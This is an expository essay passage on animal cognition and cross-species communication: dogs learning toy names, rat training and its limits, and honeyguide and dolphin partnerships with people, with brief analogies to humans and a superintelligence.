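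Chaser, another Border collie, learned far more names than Rico. Her trainers report in *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents* (Pilley and Reid, 2010) that she learned 1,022 in three years. They taught her one or two names a day. In each session they held up a toy, hid it and asked her to find it, repeating its name 20 to 40 times. They counted a name as learned only after she had picked the right toy from a group of eight in eight trials in a row.

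The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that Rico might hear "sock" as an order to fetch the sock, not as a word for it. Pilley and Reid therefore combined three commands with three names at random, and Chaser carried out the right command on the right toy. Grassmann, Kaminski and Tomasello reply in *How two word-trained dogs integrate pointing and naming* (2012) that Chaser might have learned each combination, such as "take ball", as one longer command.

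Pilley told Scientific American that "Chaser is not special." He and Reid had brought her home at eight weeks old, before they could have known how well she would learn names. If only about one dog in 30 can learn names, either they were remarkably lucky or the training made the difference. The training took four to five hours a day, or roughly 5,000 hours. The owners in the three-month study trained their dogs far less. However, people who train a dog for years and fail are less likely to publish the result. To settle the question, someone would have to train a randomly chosen litter of puppies on Chaser's schedule.

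Other gifted dogs have needed much less teaching. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues gave the owners of six such dogs a week to teach them 12 new names (*Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, 2021). Most owners spent about half an hour a day on it, playing as they liked. By the end of the week, two dogs had fetched all 12 toys correctly at least once in two tries, and the other four had fetched 11. Half an hour a day works out to less than 20 minutes of play per name, compared with nearly five hours for Chaser, although her hours also included obedience, herding and a lot of revision.

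The researchers then put the toys away. The dogs were right in 61 percent of trials after one month and 57 percent after two, when guessing would have given about 25 percent. *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024) found that five gifted dogs still remembered between three and nine of 12 names after two years.

### Names picked up by accident

Most dogs with a gift for learning names start learning them before anyone tries to teach them. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues located 41 such dogs over five years in *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* (2023). A little over half were Border collies, but the others included a Pekingese, a Shih Tzu and a German shepherd. Of the 35 owners who filled in a questionnaire, 26 had not set out to teach their dogs names and only noticed later that the dogs knew some.

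No household had two gifted dogs. Three owners each got a new puppy during the research and tried the same games with it, but none of the puppies developed a vocabulary, so an owner's method is evidently not enough to teach a dog one.

Children of about 18 months can learn a word by overhearing other people. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, tested whether ten gifted dogs could do this too. In one condition, owners named two new toys while playing with the dog. In the other, the owner and another person handled each toy and talked about it but ignored the dog. The dogs heard each name for eight minutes in total, over several short sessions, according to *How dogs learn by overhearing*, a release from Vetmeduni, the Vienna veterinary university where Dror works. They then had to fetch the toys by name from another room.

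Seven of the ten dogs learned the names in both conditions. In the first test trials, they were right 80 percent of the time when their owners had spoken to them and 100 percent when they had only overheard the names. With so few dogs and toys, the gap amounts to a few fetches, and DeMarco notes in *Some Dogs Can Learn New Words Just by Eavesdropping* that it wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also let ten ordinary dogs overhear their owners. The Debrief's *Some “Gifted” Dogs Learn Words by Overhearing Conversations* reports that some of these dogs preferred the new toys, but none showed reliable signs of having learned a name. Rochelle Newman, a language scientist at the University of Maryland, told WBHM that the overheard speech was much like how people usually talk to dogs. A gifted dog might therefore learn less from ordinary dinner-table conversation.

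In a harder version, the owner showed the dog a toy, dropped it into a bucket, and said its name only when it was out of sight, while glancing at the bucket. Five of eight gifted dogs learned the names. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Domestic Dogs Learn Words Based on Humans’ Referential Behaviour?* (2014), Tempelmann, Kaminski and Tomasello hid toys in three buckets and named one toy before the dogs had seen any of them. Three of the four word-trained dogs failed, and the fourth gave mixed results. Dror thinks her dogs used social cues such as the owner's gaze. But the dogs had seen the toy just before it disappeared, so some may instead have connected the name with the last thing they saw.

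Kaminski told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a little too strong" to say the dogs learn words in the linguist's sense. She prefers to say that they learn labels.

Some dogs, though, can apply a word they know to new toys that are used the same way. Fugazza and her colleagues taught gifted dogs one word for toys used in tugging and another for toys used in fetching. They then let the dogs play with new toys of various designs without naming them. When asked for a "pull" or a "throw", seven dogs chose a suitable toy about two thirds of the time, compared with 12.5 percent expected by chance, according to Scientific American.

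### Buttons for talking back

A dog that understands a word still can't say it. Some owners try to get around this with a soundboard, a set of buttons that each play a recorded word when the dog steps on it. Videos of dogs that seem to converse this way have drawn large audiences, but an owner who expects a message can easily find one in a few presses.

In 2024, psychologists Amalia Bastos, Federico Rossano and their colleagues published an experiment on whether dogs trained with word buttons understand them. They tested 59 dogs, about half in person and half in trials the owners ran at home. A person either pressed a button or spoke its word, and the researchers recorded what the dog did next. Dogs responded appropriately to words about playing and going outside, such as by looking for a toy or going to the door. It made no difference whether the word came from the owner or a stranger, or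 from a voice or a button. The results for food words were less clear.

The dogs had therefore linked some recorded words with what usually follows them. This result is useful, but dogs learn similar links without buttons, such as when a dog runs to the door on hearing "walk".

Later that year Bastos, Rossano and two colleagues analyzed dogs' own button presses. Owners of 152 dogs had logged about 195,000 presses by their dogs over 21 months. The dogs pressed some pairs, such as "outside" with "potty" and "food" with "water", more often than they would have by chance, and they weren't just copying their owners' presses. However, the owners kept the records, and the records couldn't show what a dog meant. A dog that wants to go out and also needs to relieve itself could press both buttons without combining their meanings, just as Washoe may have signed "water" and then "bird".

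In a stronger test, the dog would know something its owner didn't, such as which of two cupboards holds a toy, and researchers would check whether it used the buttons to tell the owner. This could also show whether a dog presses buttons to tell people things or only to get what it wants.

### Following a finger

If someone hides food under one of two cups and points to that cup, most dogs choose it. Chimpanzees often don't, although their brains are several times as large.

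According to the domestication account, dogs evolved this skill by living with people. As evidence, Tempelmann and her colleagues cite that dogs follow pointing better than chimpanzees and wolves do, and that puppies can do it very young. Further evidence comes from foxes that researchers in Siberia had bred for many generations, choosing only those least afraid of people and least aggressive toward them. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues reported that the young of these foxes followed human gestures as well as puppies did, and better than young foxes from an ordinary line. Nobody had bred the foxes for understanding gestures, so the skill may have come with tameness.

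Critics say the comparisons mix up the effects of breeding and experience. In 2008 Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne, the psychologist who disputed Kanzi's scores, reported that wolves raised by people could follow pointing at least as well as pet dogs, while dogs in a shelter did badly. Grassmann and her colleagues acknowledge that chimpanzees show some sensitivity to pointing when researchers change the test or the animals' surroundings. The results from the chimpanzees that rivaled pet dogs in the study by Hopkins and his colleagues also suggest that experience matters.

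Two studies from 2021 strengthened the case that breeding helps dogs understand human gestures. Hannah Salomons, Hare and their colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, and gave the wolves far more human contact. The dogs were still better at using human gestures, although the two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control. Emily Bray and her colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old retrievers and found that genes accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation in how well the puppies followed pointing. Breeding probably gives puppies a head start, and experience then affects how well an adult dog or wolf does.

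Chimpanzees may fail at pointing because they don't expect help. In 2004 Hare and Michael Tomasello tested them with two similar gestures. When a person pointed helpfully at the cup with food, the chimpanzees mostly ignored the hint. When a person competing for the food stretched an arm toward the cup but couldn't reach it, they chose that cup much more often. They could evidently use the direction of an arm to find food. Among chimpanzees, though, rivals often reach for food, while strangers rarely reveal where it is.

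A pupil's readiness to attend to the teacher can therefore matter as much as its general ability. Dogs can learn from a pointing finger because they treat it as meant for them, while cleverer animals fail to learn from it. But attention is not always enough, since the 33 dogs that failed to learn two names were eager throughout.

Even word-trained dogs don't interpret pointing quite as children do. Grassmann and her colleagues asked two of them for a familiar toy by name while pointing at an unfamiliar one. The dogs tended to approach the unfamiliar toy, then fetch the named one. When young children were given a similar mixed message, such as hearing "the car" while someone pointed at an unfamiliar object, they handed over the unfamiliar object, perhaps because they assumed it was some kind of car. The dogs seem to have used the pointing to decide where to look rather than to work out what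 the word meant.

### Attachment without much understanding

Dogs also pay attention to people because they are attached to them. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth studied attachment in infants by watching them in an unfamiliar room while a parent and a stranger came and went. In 1998 József Topál and his colleagues did the same with 51 dogs and their owners. The dogs played and explored more with the owner than with the stranger, and they waited by the door after the owner left.

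The owner was always in the room first, so the dogs might have lost interest in it by the time they were alone with the stranger. Robyn Palmer and Deborah Custance repeated the test in 2008 and let the stranger go first for half the dogs. The dogs still explored and played more when their owners were there.

This bond affects how dogs approach a problem. In 2013 Lisa Horn and her colleagues gave dogs a toy that released food when they handled it correctly. The dogs kept trying longer when their owner was in the room, even if the owner said nothing. A stranger's presence didn't have the same effect. An owner can therefore help a dog learn without explaining anything.

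A dog and a person can also start to bond before they know each other well. Márta Gácsi and her colleagues found in 2001 that dogs in rescue centers began to show attachment to a person after just three ten-minute sessions together. People often misread what their dogs feel, and most dogs never learn the names of their toys, yet the two can live together happily for years.

Owners decide most of how they and their dogs live together. In the survey of gifted dogs, nearly all the dogs joined their owners at between six and twelve weeks old, and at least 70 percent were neutered. Writers who imagine people as the pets of a superintelligence are usually thinking of this imbalance of control.

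Dogs do have some influence over their own learning. They often start the games in which they learn names, and a few owners said that their dogs had trouble learning the name of a toy they disliked. But Dror and her colleagues estimated that the six dogs in the three-month study were limited mostly by how much time their owners had for teaching. When the owners had to teach 12 names in a week, all six dogs learned at least 11.

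## What rats can and cannot be trained to do

The owners in the dog experiments did much of the teaching at home, each in their own way. A psychologist working with rats can control what the animal hears, when it eats and which movement earns a reward. Experiments with rats therefore show more clearly what rewards alone can teach.

### Training in small steps

A trainer who waits for an untrained rat to press a lever may wait a long time. The psychologist B. F. Skinner got around this by rewarding rough approximations first. The trainer might give the rat food for facing the lever, later only for walking up to it, then only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it. Psychologists call this shaping. It works because a rewarded rat does more of what it was just doing, but never in exactly the same way, so the trainer can reward whichever versions come closer to the goal.

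Once the rat presses reliably, the rewards can become rarer. In *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015) gave thirsty rats water for every correct press at first, then for every second one on average, then for every fourth, and the rats kept pressing.

Animals sometimes need to learn an easier task before a harder one. In *An Automated Canine Line-Up for Detection Dog Research*, the first dogs made little progress in finding a target odor, so the researchers had them search for the smell of hot dogs before returning to the target odor. All 12 dogs detected the target with more than 85 percent accuracy within 23 days.

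The animal never needs to know what the trainer wants. Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for exhibits and television, describe a "dancing" chicken in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). It pulled a loop that started a four-note tune, stepped onto a disc and scratched vigorously for 15 seconds until a feeder opened. Once on the disc, it only had to stand there, but visitors thought it had turned on a jukebox and was dancing. The Brelands had wanted a chicken that stood still on a platform, but more than half of the chickens scratched while they waited, so the Brelands built the act around the scratching.

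### Rats that find mines and disease

The charity APOPO trains African giant pouched rats to signal when they smell explosives. The rats are too light to set off a landmine. In 2011 Alan Poling and colleagues reported that rats had searched 93,400 square meters of land in Mozambique and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People with metal detectors found no mines that the rats had missed. The rats gave about one false alarm for every 300 square meters.

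APOPO also trains these rats to smell tuberculosis in sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. In *Evaluation of Giant African Pouched Rats for Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, seven rats had learned to pause for at least five seconds over a positive sample. The staff who ran the sessions didn't know which patients had the disease, so they couldn't give the answer away as Clever Hans's questioners did. In 2010 Poling and other colleagues reported on 10,523 patients, 13.3 percent of whom had tested positive under a microscope. Rats then checked the samples and helped to identify 620 more patients with tuberculosis, an increase of 44 percent.

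*Scent detection of Brucella abortus by African giant pouched rats* describes rats that learned within three months to detect by smell a bacterium that infects cattle and people. In one phase, they picked out about 88 percent of the positive samples and wrongly signaled at 1 percent of the others. When the researchers added another bacterium, *E. coli*, as a distraction, the rats picked out 82 percent of the positive samples and wrongly signaled at 6 percent of the others. The samples were laboratory cultures, and those from sick animals might be harder to identify.

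The trainers can't smell any of this, and couldn't describe it to a rat if they could. They use a laboratory test to find out which samples are positive, and they reward the rat accordingly. A trainer can therefore teach a skill she lacks if she can check the answers. But *Canine Olfaction* suggests that the remaining limits on dogs' scent work may come from people's incomplete understanding of smell, and the same may be true of rats.

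### Hide-and-seek

Rats can also be trained with rewards other than food and water. In 2019 Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and their colleagues reported that they had taught rats to play hide-and-seek with a person, using tickling and rough play as the reward. According to *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek*, the rats quickly learned both roles in a room of 30 square meters. Each round began at a box. If the experimenter shut the rat in, it had to search for her once the box opened, and if she left the box open, it had to hide.

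*The neurobiology of play* quotes researchers who found that hiding rats rarely called and preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones. Seeking rats had no such preference.

*Future Portrait of the Athletic Brain* treats the game as evidence that rats will do a task just for fun. In support, some rats ran off and hid again after the experimenter found them, even though this delayed their tickling. It is less clear that the rats understood what a person could see. A hiding rat may choose a dark place because it feels safer waiting there, while a seeking rat doesn't have to choose a place to wait. To test this, researchers could offer hiding rats two equally dark boxes, only one of which opens toward the person.

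### Taste, light and sickness

A rat can learn two elaborate roles but not every simple connection between a warning and a harm, as John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966. They let thirsty rats drink flavored water from a spout that flashed a light and clicked whenever a rat licked it. Afterwards they made some rats sick and gave others an electric shock. They then tested the rats' reactions to the flavor separately from their reactions to the light and click.

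The rats that had been sick avoided the flavor but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Both groups had received the same warnings, and each warning worked for one kind of harm, so the rats could evidently perceive them all. In later experiments, rats avoided a flavor even when the sickness came hours after they tasted it, whereas a rat learning to press a lever usually needs its reward within seconds.

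This makes sense for an animal that eats at night and learns which foods are bad by getting sick. Animals that choose food by sight learn differently. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, then made them sick. The quail learned to avoid blue water, but the rats avoided only sour water.

A trainer who wants to teach a rat that some water will make it ill may succeed after one try if she marks the water with a flavor. If she marks it with a light instead, she will fail however long she tries, and she might wrongly conclude that the rat can't learn the lesson. Her failure with the light is a channel limit, though an odd one, because the rat can see the light and can learn to treat it as a warning of other dangers.

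### When instinct takes over

Breland and Breland found that trained behavior can also deteriorate after an animal has learned it. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, starting with a single coin close to the bank. The pigs learned fast and worked eagerly, but over the following weeks or months, one after another began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground and tossing them in the air with their snouts. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet and no longer earn enough food for the day.

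A raccoon had similar trouble. It learned to drop one coin into a metal box, though it was slow to let go. When it had to deposit two, it rubbed them together for seconds or minutes, as raccoons do when they clean a crayfish. The rubbing got worse with time, although it brought no reward.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". The animals had slipped from what they had learned into their species' way of handling food. Greater hunger made the drift worse, so a stronger incentive did not help. Of the four limits, a motivational limit comes closest to describing this, but the fit isn't neat. The pig could do the task and wanted the food, but its appetite also drove it to treat the coins like something to eat.

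None of these examples involved rats. The Brelands gave no figure for how often drift ruined an act, but they reported that about 20 percent of chickens failed at one task because the birds dragged plastic capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor. The Brelands gave up their behaviorist assumption that any animal could learn to make any response to any signal about equally well.

### Rules that apply to new cases

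Murphy, Mondragón and Murphy (2008), in *Rule Learning by Rats*, tested whether rats learn a rule or only the examples they are trained on. They played rats three tones in a row and gave them food if the first and last tones were the same and the middle one was different, as in low-high-low or high-low-high. They gave no food after sequences such as low-low-high.

After 75 one-hour sessions, the researchers switched to two new tones and stopped giving food. The rats still kept their heads in the food trough about 40 percent longer during sequences that fitted the pattern, once the researchers had subtracted the rats' time there beforehand. This result excludes two of the 16 rats, which had failed to learn the original tones.

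The psychologist Michael Corballis objected that a rat could compare the first and last tones and ignore the middle one, or recognize the pattern the way people recognize a tune in a different key. In *Rats do learn XYX rules* (2009), Mondragón and her co-authors replied that comparing two tones in particular positions is itself a rule. They also pointed to an earlier experiment with light and darkness, in which three groups of rats each learned a different pattern. If the rats had used shortcuts, some patterns should have been harder than others, but the groups did about equally well. But with only five rats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

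The rats could have used an even simpler shortcut, the number of times the tone changed. It changed twice in every rewarded sequence, such as low-high-low, and only once in every other sequence, such as low-low-high. A rat that expected food after two changes would have passed the test with the new tones too. Mondragón and colleagues argue that the total amount of change in pitch couldn't have helped, because all the sequences used the same two tones, but two jumps between those tones add up to more change than one. Playing three different tones in a row would help test this explanation, because the pitch would change twice without the first tone returning. Budgerigars provide stronger evidence that an animal can learn such patterns. *Structured Sequence Learning* says they applied patterns of this general kind to entirely new sounds, and that similarity between the sounds can't explain the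 result.

How fast rats learn is further evidence that they use rules. *Pattern Structure and Rule Induction* (Fountain, 2008) describes experiments in which rats learned to anticipate a series of quantities. They did best when each quantity was smaller than the last, worse with 14-5-5-1-0, and worse again with 14-1-3-7-0, which takes more rules to describe. Fountain concludes that rats learn rules and simple associations at the same time.

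Maes and colleagues trained rats on a harder rule, that a pair of signals means the opposite of either signal alone. For example, pressing the lever brought water when a buzzer or a light came on alone, but not when the two came on together. A second pair of signals worked the other way around, with water only when both came together. After 27 days, the researchers introduced two new signals, one at a time, for another nine days. Then they presented the new signals together for the first time.

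None of the 24 rats used the rule. When each new signal had meant water, the rats also pressed in response to the pair. The researchers then gave 48 people a similar task, with golden coins as the reward, and 26 of them used the rule.

People were clearly better at this than rats. But 22 of the 48 participants, who were mostly students, didn't use the rule either. They could surely have understood the sentence "a pair means the opposite of its parts", but they didn't think of it or didn't trust it. So failing this test doesn't prove that rats can't understand the rule. A researcher could explain it to the students afterwards, but not to the rats.

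### Tasks on which rats and pigeons do better

The argument from the dog places all minds on a single scale. If such a scale existed, people should do better than rats and pigeons at every task, allowing for differences in their senses.

In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder tested pigeons on the Monty Hall problem. A prize lies behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize, and the player may then switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think it makes no difference. The pigeons pecked at lit keys instead of choosing doors. They switched about a third of the time on the first day and 96 percent of the time after a month. Students still switched only about two thirds of the time after 200 rounds. The pigeons had much more practice, but they also had no theory about the odds that could mislead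 them.

In 2014, Ben Vermaercke and colleagues trained rats to sort striped patterns into two categories that depended on the width and angle of the stripes together, so no simple rule separated the categories. The rats then sorted new patterns better than people did, apparently because they went by overall similarity.

A comparison of navigation is weaker evidence. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, people were better overall at finding a goal in 25 mazes, but rats did better in three, which could be due to chance. Ants and bees are a clearer case. The linguist Noam Chomsky mentions that they can navigate in ways that people can't match without instruments.

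People outperform rats at most kinds of thinking, and a superintelligence would by definition outperform people at almost all of them. But if rats can do better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two minds are, or to tell whether one gap is as large as another.

### The prime-number maze

Chomsky's best-known example of a task that no training could teach is running a prime number maze. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), a talk at the Vatican, he says that rats can't learn to do this because "they simply lack the relevant concept in their cognitive repertoire." In such a maze, according to the blog post *Cognitive Capacity*, the rat has to turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh branches, and so on through the prime numbers, perhaps up to the 97th.

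Chomsky had used an earlier version of the rat example three decades before. In *Things No Amount of Learning Can Teach* (1983), an interview with John Gliedman, he imagined a rat that always fails a complicated maze because it can't look at the maze in the right way. He didn't say there what made the maze so hard. He used the rat in both places to argue that human minds must have limits too.

Chomsky cites no experiment for his claim about primes, and no one appears to have published a test of the maze. He is very probably right about rats, but the result of such a test would be harder to interpret than his example suggests.

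A rat might pass a prime-number maze test without any idea of a prime number. If the maze had only seven branches, the rat could memorize the turns. To rule that out, the researchers would have to train it on, say, the first 30 branches and then test it at the 31st and 37th.

A rat might also fail because it loses count of the branches, as most people would by the 97th, rather than because of anything to do with primes. Rats have some sense of position in a series. In 1986 Hank Davis and Sheree Anne Bradford reported that rats could learn to enter a particular tunnel in a row of six, such as the fourth. But telling the 96th branch from the 97th is much harder. A fair test would include a maze of the same length with an easier rule, such as turning at every third branch. If rats learned that rule but never learned the primes, losing count would be a poor explanation for their failure.

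Researchers should also test people in the maze. Many people who know what a prime number is might never guess that the turns depend on primes, just as 22 people missed the opposites rule. Once told, they could work out every turn with a pencil. Nobody knows how to tell a rat the rule, so the case that rats cannot represent it rests mainly on how much they would have to learn first. To recognize 97 as prime, a rat would need a grasp of exact large numbers and some idea of division, and there is no good evidence that rats can learn either.

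### Apes, dogs and rats compared

The table gives the most likely limit for each lesson. Several entries are uncertain because nobody has changed the signal, the teacher and the reward one at a time.

| Pupil | Lesson | Method | Amount of training | Where it stopped | Likeliest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viki, a chimpanzee | Speaking English | Life in a human home, with speech lessons | Nearly 7 years | Four words | Channel |
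| Washoe, a chimpanzee | Sign language | Life with people who signed | About 4 years | Some 130 signs, with no clear grammar | Unclear, perhaps motivational |
| Kanzi, a bonobo | Understanding English | Immersion from infancy | Years of daily use | Used word order, but usually brought one thing when asked for two | Representational, not proven |
| 33 ordinary dogs | Names of two toys | Play with their owners | 3 months | Very little sign of learning | Unclear, perhaps representational or too little practice |
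| Chaser, a Border collie | Names of toys | Repetition, one or two names a day | 3 years, 4 to 5 hours a day | 1,022 names, when her trainers stopped | None reached |
| Pouched rats | The smell of a bacterium | Rewards for correct signals | Up to 3 months | Found 82 to 88 percent of positive samples | None clearly reached |
| Garcia and Koelling's rats | That a light and noise warn of sickness | Sickness after drinking | Several pairings | Did not avoid the light and noise | Channel, since a flavor worked |
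| 24 laboratory rats | That a pair means the opposite of its parts | Water for correct presses | 36 days | Learned the examples, but none applied the rule | Perhaps representational, though many people also missed it |

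## What animals get across to people

A human trying to instruct a superintelligence would be more like an animal that gets a person to do something than like an animal trainer. Some wild animals regularly get people to do things without being trained to.

### The bird that leads people to honey

The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax. Wild bees often nest inside trees and sting intruders, so the bird has trouble reaching the wax even when it knows where a nest is. People can open a nest but may spend all day looking for one.

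*Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes how honey-hunters and honeyguide birds work together. A hunter attracts a honeyguide by calling, whistling or banging on trees. The bird comes over, gives a chattering call and flies toward a bees' nest, and the hunter follows. He subdues the bees and harvests the nest with fire and tools, and the bird eats the wax he leaves behind. The bird can also start the exchange by calling to people, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016).

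In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested the call that Yao honey-hunters use in Mozambique, a trill followed by a grunt. Compared with other human and animal sounds of similar loudness, the call raised the chance of being guided by a honeyguide from about 33 percent to 66 percent, and the chance of finding a nest this way from 17 percent to 54 percent. The birds were therefore responding to the call itself rather than to any noise or voice.

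These figures imply that guiding led to a nest about four times in five with the call, but only about half the time with other sounds. The call may therefore also help keep the bird's attention along the way. In *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 74 of 77 honey-hunters who use honeyguides said they made sounds to keep the bird's attention while following it. Some praise the bird, plead with it or flirt with it, though presumably it only needs to hear that someone is still there.

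Honey-hunters elsewhere use other calls, such as the whistles of the Hadza in Tanzania. Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood played recordings of the Hadza whistles and the Yao call to honeyguides in Tanzania and Mozambique (*Culturally-determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, 2023). BirdGuides' *Honeyguides lead people to honey study finds* reports that the birds in Tanzania were over three times more likely to cooperate when they heard the whistles than when they heard the Yao call. The birds in Mozambique were almost twice as likely to cooperate in response to the Yao call as to the whistles.

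Guiding seems to be innate. Honeyguides hatch in the nests of other species, so they can't copy their parents, and *Guides and cheats* presents evidence that every honeyguide can guide. But the researchers think the birds learn which sound the local people use, according to the University of Cambridge. The recordings alone can't rule out that the two populations inherited different preferences. But learning is the more natural explanation, because the calls are human traditions and could change much faster than the birds evolve.

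People can follow a honeyguide without knowing why it leads them where it does. The bird usually leads them to a bees' nest, but sometimes it leads them to a different animal, such as a snake. One explanation is that it is punishing people who gave it no wax last time. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) compares this with four other explanations, including that the bird is warning people or has misremembered where a nest is. The researchers consider punishment unlikely, but even people who have worked with honeyguides all their lives have had to guess at the reason.

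### Dolphins and net fishers

In Laguna, in southern Brazil, fishers and wild bottlenose dolphins have caught mullet together for more than a century. The fishers stand along the edge of a canal while dolphins herd the mullet toward them. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the fish, so they throw their nets when a dolphin gives a cue, usually a sudden deep dive.

Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, tracked dolphins and fishers with drones, sonar, underwater microphones and GPS wristbands. They sorted 2,805 encounters by what each group did.

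| What the dolphin did | What the fishers did | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a cue | Cast their nets promptly and close by | 45.8% |
| Gave no cue | Cast their nets anyway | 33.9% |
| Gave a cue | Cast too late or too far away | 11.7% |
| Gave a cue | Did not cast | 8.6% |

The fishers therefore responded correctly to about seven in ten cues, and these encounters produced 86 percent of the mullet they caught. A fisher's odds of catching any mullet were about 17 times higher when dolphins were present. That estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 300 times, but the benefit is clear.

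Fishers might also do well alongside dolphins because both turn up when fish are plentiful. Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, checked this by counting the mullet with sonar during the fishing. Casting on cue affected the catch 2.44 times as much as the number of fish did. Fishers caught an average of nearly six mullet per event in the 280 events where they responded to a cue, and little more than one in the other 220. Some of this difference may come from more nets being cast, because several fishers can respond to the same cue.

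The dolphins' gains are harder to measure. Cantor and colleagues found that after a well-timed cast, dolphins dived longer and made more of the rapid clicks they use when closing in on prey. Sonar images also showed dolphins taking fish from the nets, but nobody has counted how many they catch. Dolphins that cooperate have a survival rate about 13 percent higher than those that don't. This may be mainly because they spend more time near the fishers on the canal and less around the illegal nets that kill dolphins elsewhere in the lagoon.

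Simon Ingram, a marine biologist who has studied the dolphins, said it was "almost as if the dolphins are training the humans," according to PBS's *When wild dolphins help humans fish, both benefit*. Fishers who cast on the dolphins' cue catch fish more often than when they cast at other times, though far from always, much as a trainer may reward only some of a rat's correct lever presses. But the dolphins probably don't meet Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching, because herding fish toward the nets seems to benefit them rather than disadvantage them.

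### Why these partnerships work

In both partnerships, the animal knows something useful that the people don't. People can do far more than a honeyguide, but the bird knows where the bees are. The two sides' goals are also compatible, since the bird eats wax, the hunter mostly wants honey, and a school of mullet is big enough to share.

The signals are simple. A honeyguide only has to convey "this way", and a dolphin "now". People supply everything else, including the fire, the nets and the knowledge of what to do next.

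The people also have to pay attention, and they do so because it is worth their while. As catches of mullet in the region fell, dolphins and fishers worked together less often. In a simulation by Cantor and his colleagues, the partnership died out within 40 to 60 years if the mullet collapsed. A dolphin can't do much about a fisher who has stopped watching for its cues. (A similar question about mutual benefit comes up when people ask why humans don't trade with ants.)

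A partnership can also depend on a few individuals. *Guides and cheats* explains that only some dolphins cooperate with fishers, and that orcas once helped people hunt whales in a similar way. The partnership with orcas ended partly because someone accidentally killed one of the most cooperative ones.

These animals don't need to understand people to influence them. A honeyguide can benefit from a hunter's fire without knowing how he lights it. But the animals only get people to do what people already want to do and know how to do. A honeyguide can change where a hunter goes, but there is no sign that it can change what he is looking for. A human trying to give a superintelligence new goals would be attempting something much harder.

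### Reading a dog's mood

A honey-hunter can use a bird's signal without knowing much about the bird. People who live with dogs want to know what their dog is feeling, and usually think they can tell. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne, the psychologist who disputed Kanzi's scores, tested how people make that judgment. Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes how they filmed a dog in situations they expected it to enjoy, such as being offered a treat or its leash, and in others they expected it to dislike, such as a gentle scolding or the appearance of a vacuum cleaner.

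In the first experiment, 383 people rated the dog's mood in clips that showed either the dog in its surroundings or the dog alone. They could tell the good situations from the bad ones when they saw the surroundings, but their average ratings did not distinguish the two when they saw only the dog, according to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*.

Molinaro and Wynne then edited the clips so that the dog seemed to be reacting to something else, and showed them to another 485 people. People said the dog was agitated when it seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, but happy and calm when they saw the same reaction with a leash. Yet when asked what they had based their answers on, they chose the situation least often, as BBC Science Focus' *Think you understand your dog?* reports. People in a good mood also tended to think the dog was happier.

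The first experiment doesn't prove that people are bad at reading dogs, because the researchers classed the clips by situation and didn't try to establish what the dog felt. If the dog behaved much the same whether it saw a leash or a vacuum cleaner, its behavior may have given people little to go on, and it was sensible to consider the situation instead. The second experiment is stronger evidence. Even when the dog's reaction didn't fit the situation, people tended to go by the situation, and most of them believed they were judging the dog.

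The participants also didn't know this dog. Owners who have been attached to their dogs for years might do better, although Molinaro's father, who had acted in the videos, got the edited clips wrong too.

Studies of whether general experience with dogs helps people read their emotions have had mixed results. Faunalytics reports that the more experienced participants were less likely to recognize negative emotions. But *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs* (Wan, Bolger and Champagne, 2012) tested 2,163 people and found that those with more experience were much better at recognizing fear, though not happiness. Experts had picked its clips as examples of happy or fearful behavior, so the signs of fear may have been clearer than in the other study. Experience may help people recognize obvious fear but not slight unease.

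People are somewhat better at judging how excited an animal is than at judging whether it feels good or bad. In *Human recognition of emotional valence and arousal of zoo animals*, Hiisivuori, Telkänranta and colleagues found this difference when they showed zoo visitors short clips of macaques, tigers and wild goats without any context.

Animals sometimes read people better than people read them. The horse Clever Hans, for example, noticed cues that his questioners didn't know they were giving.

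### Whale and bonobo calls

Scientists who record animals systematically have learned more about their signals, but so far they can't translate them.

Sperm whales communicate with codas, short patterns of clicks. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analyzed 8,719 codas from whales in the eastern Caribbean. They found that the whales vary the rhythm and tempo of a coda, gradually stretch or shorten it, and sometimes add an extra click. In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that the clicks also differ in ways that resemble the difference between two vowels.

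These discoveries describe how codas are built. Some codas are known to show which clan a whale belongs to, but researchers know very little about what the rest mean. It is also unclear whether the whales attend to all of these differences. An alien measuring the pauses in human speech might likewise find patterns that no speaker cares about.

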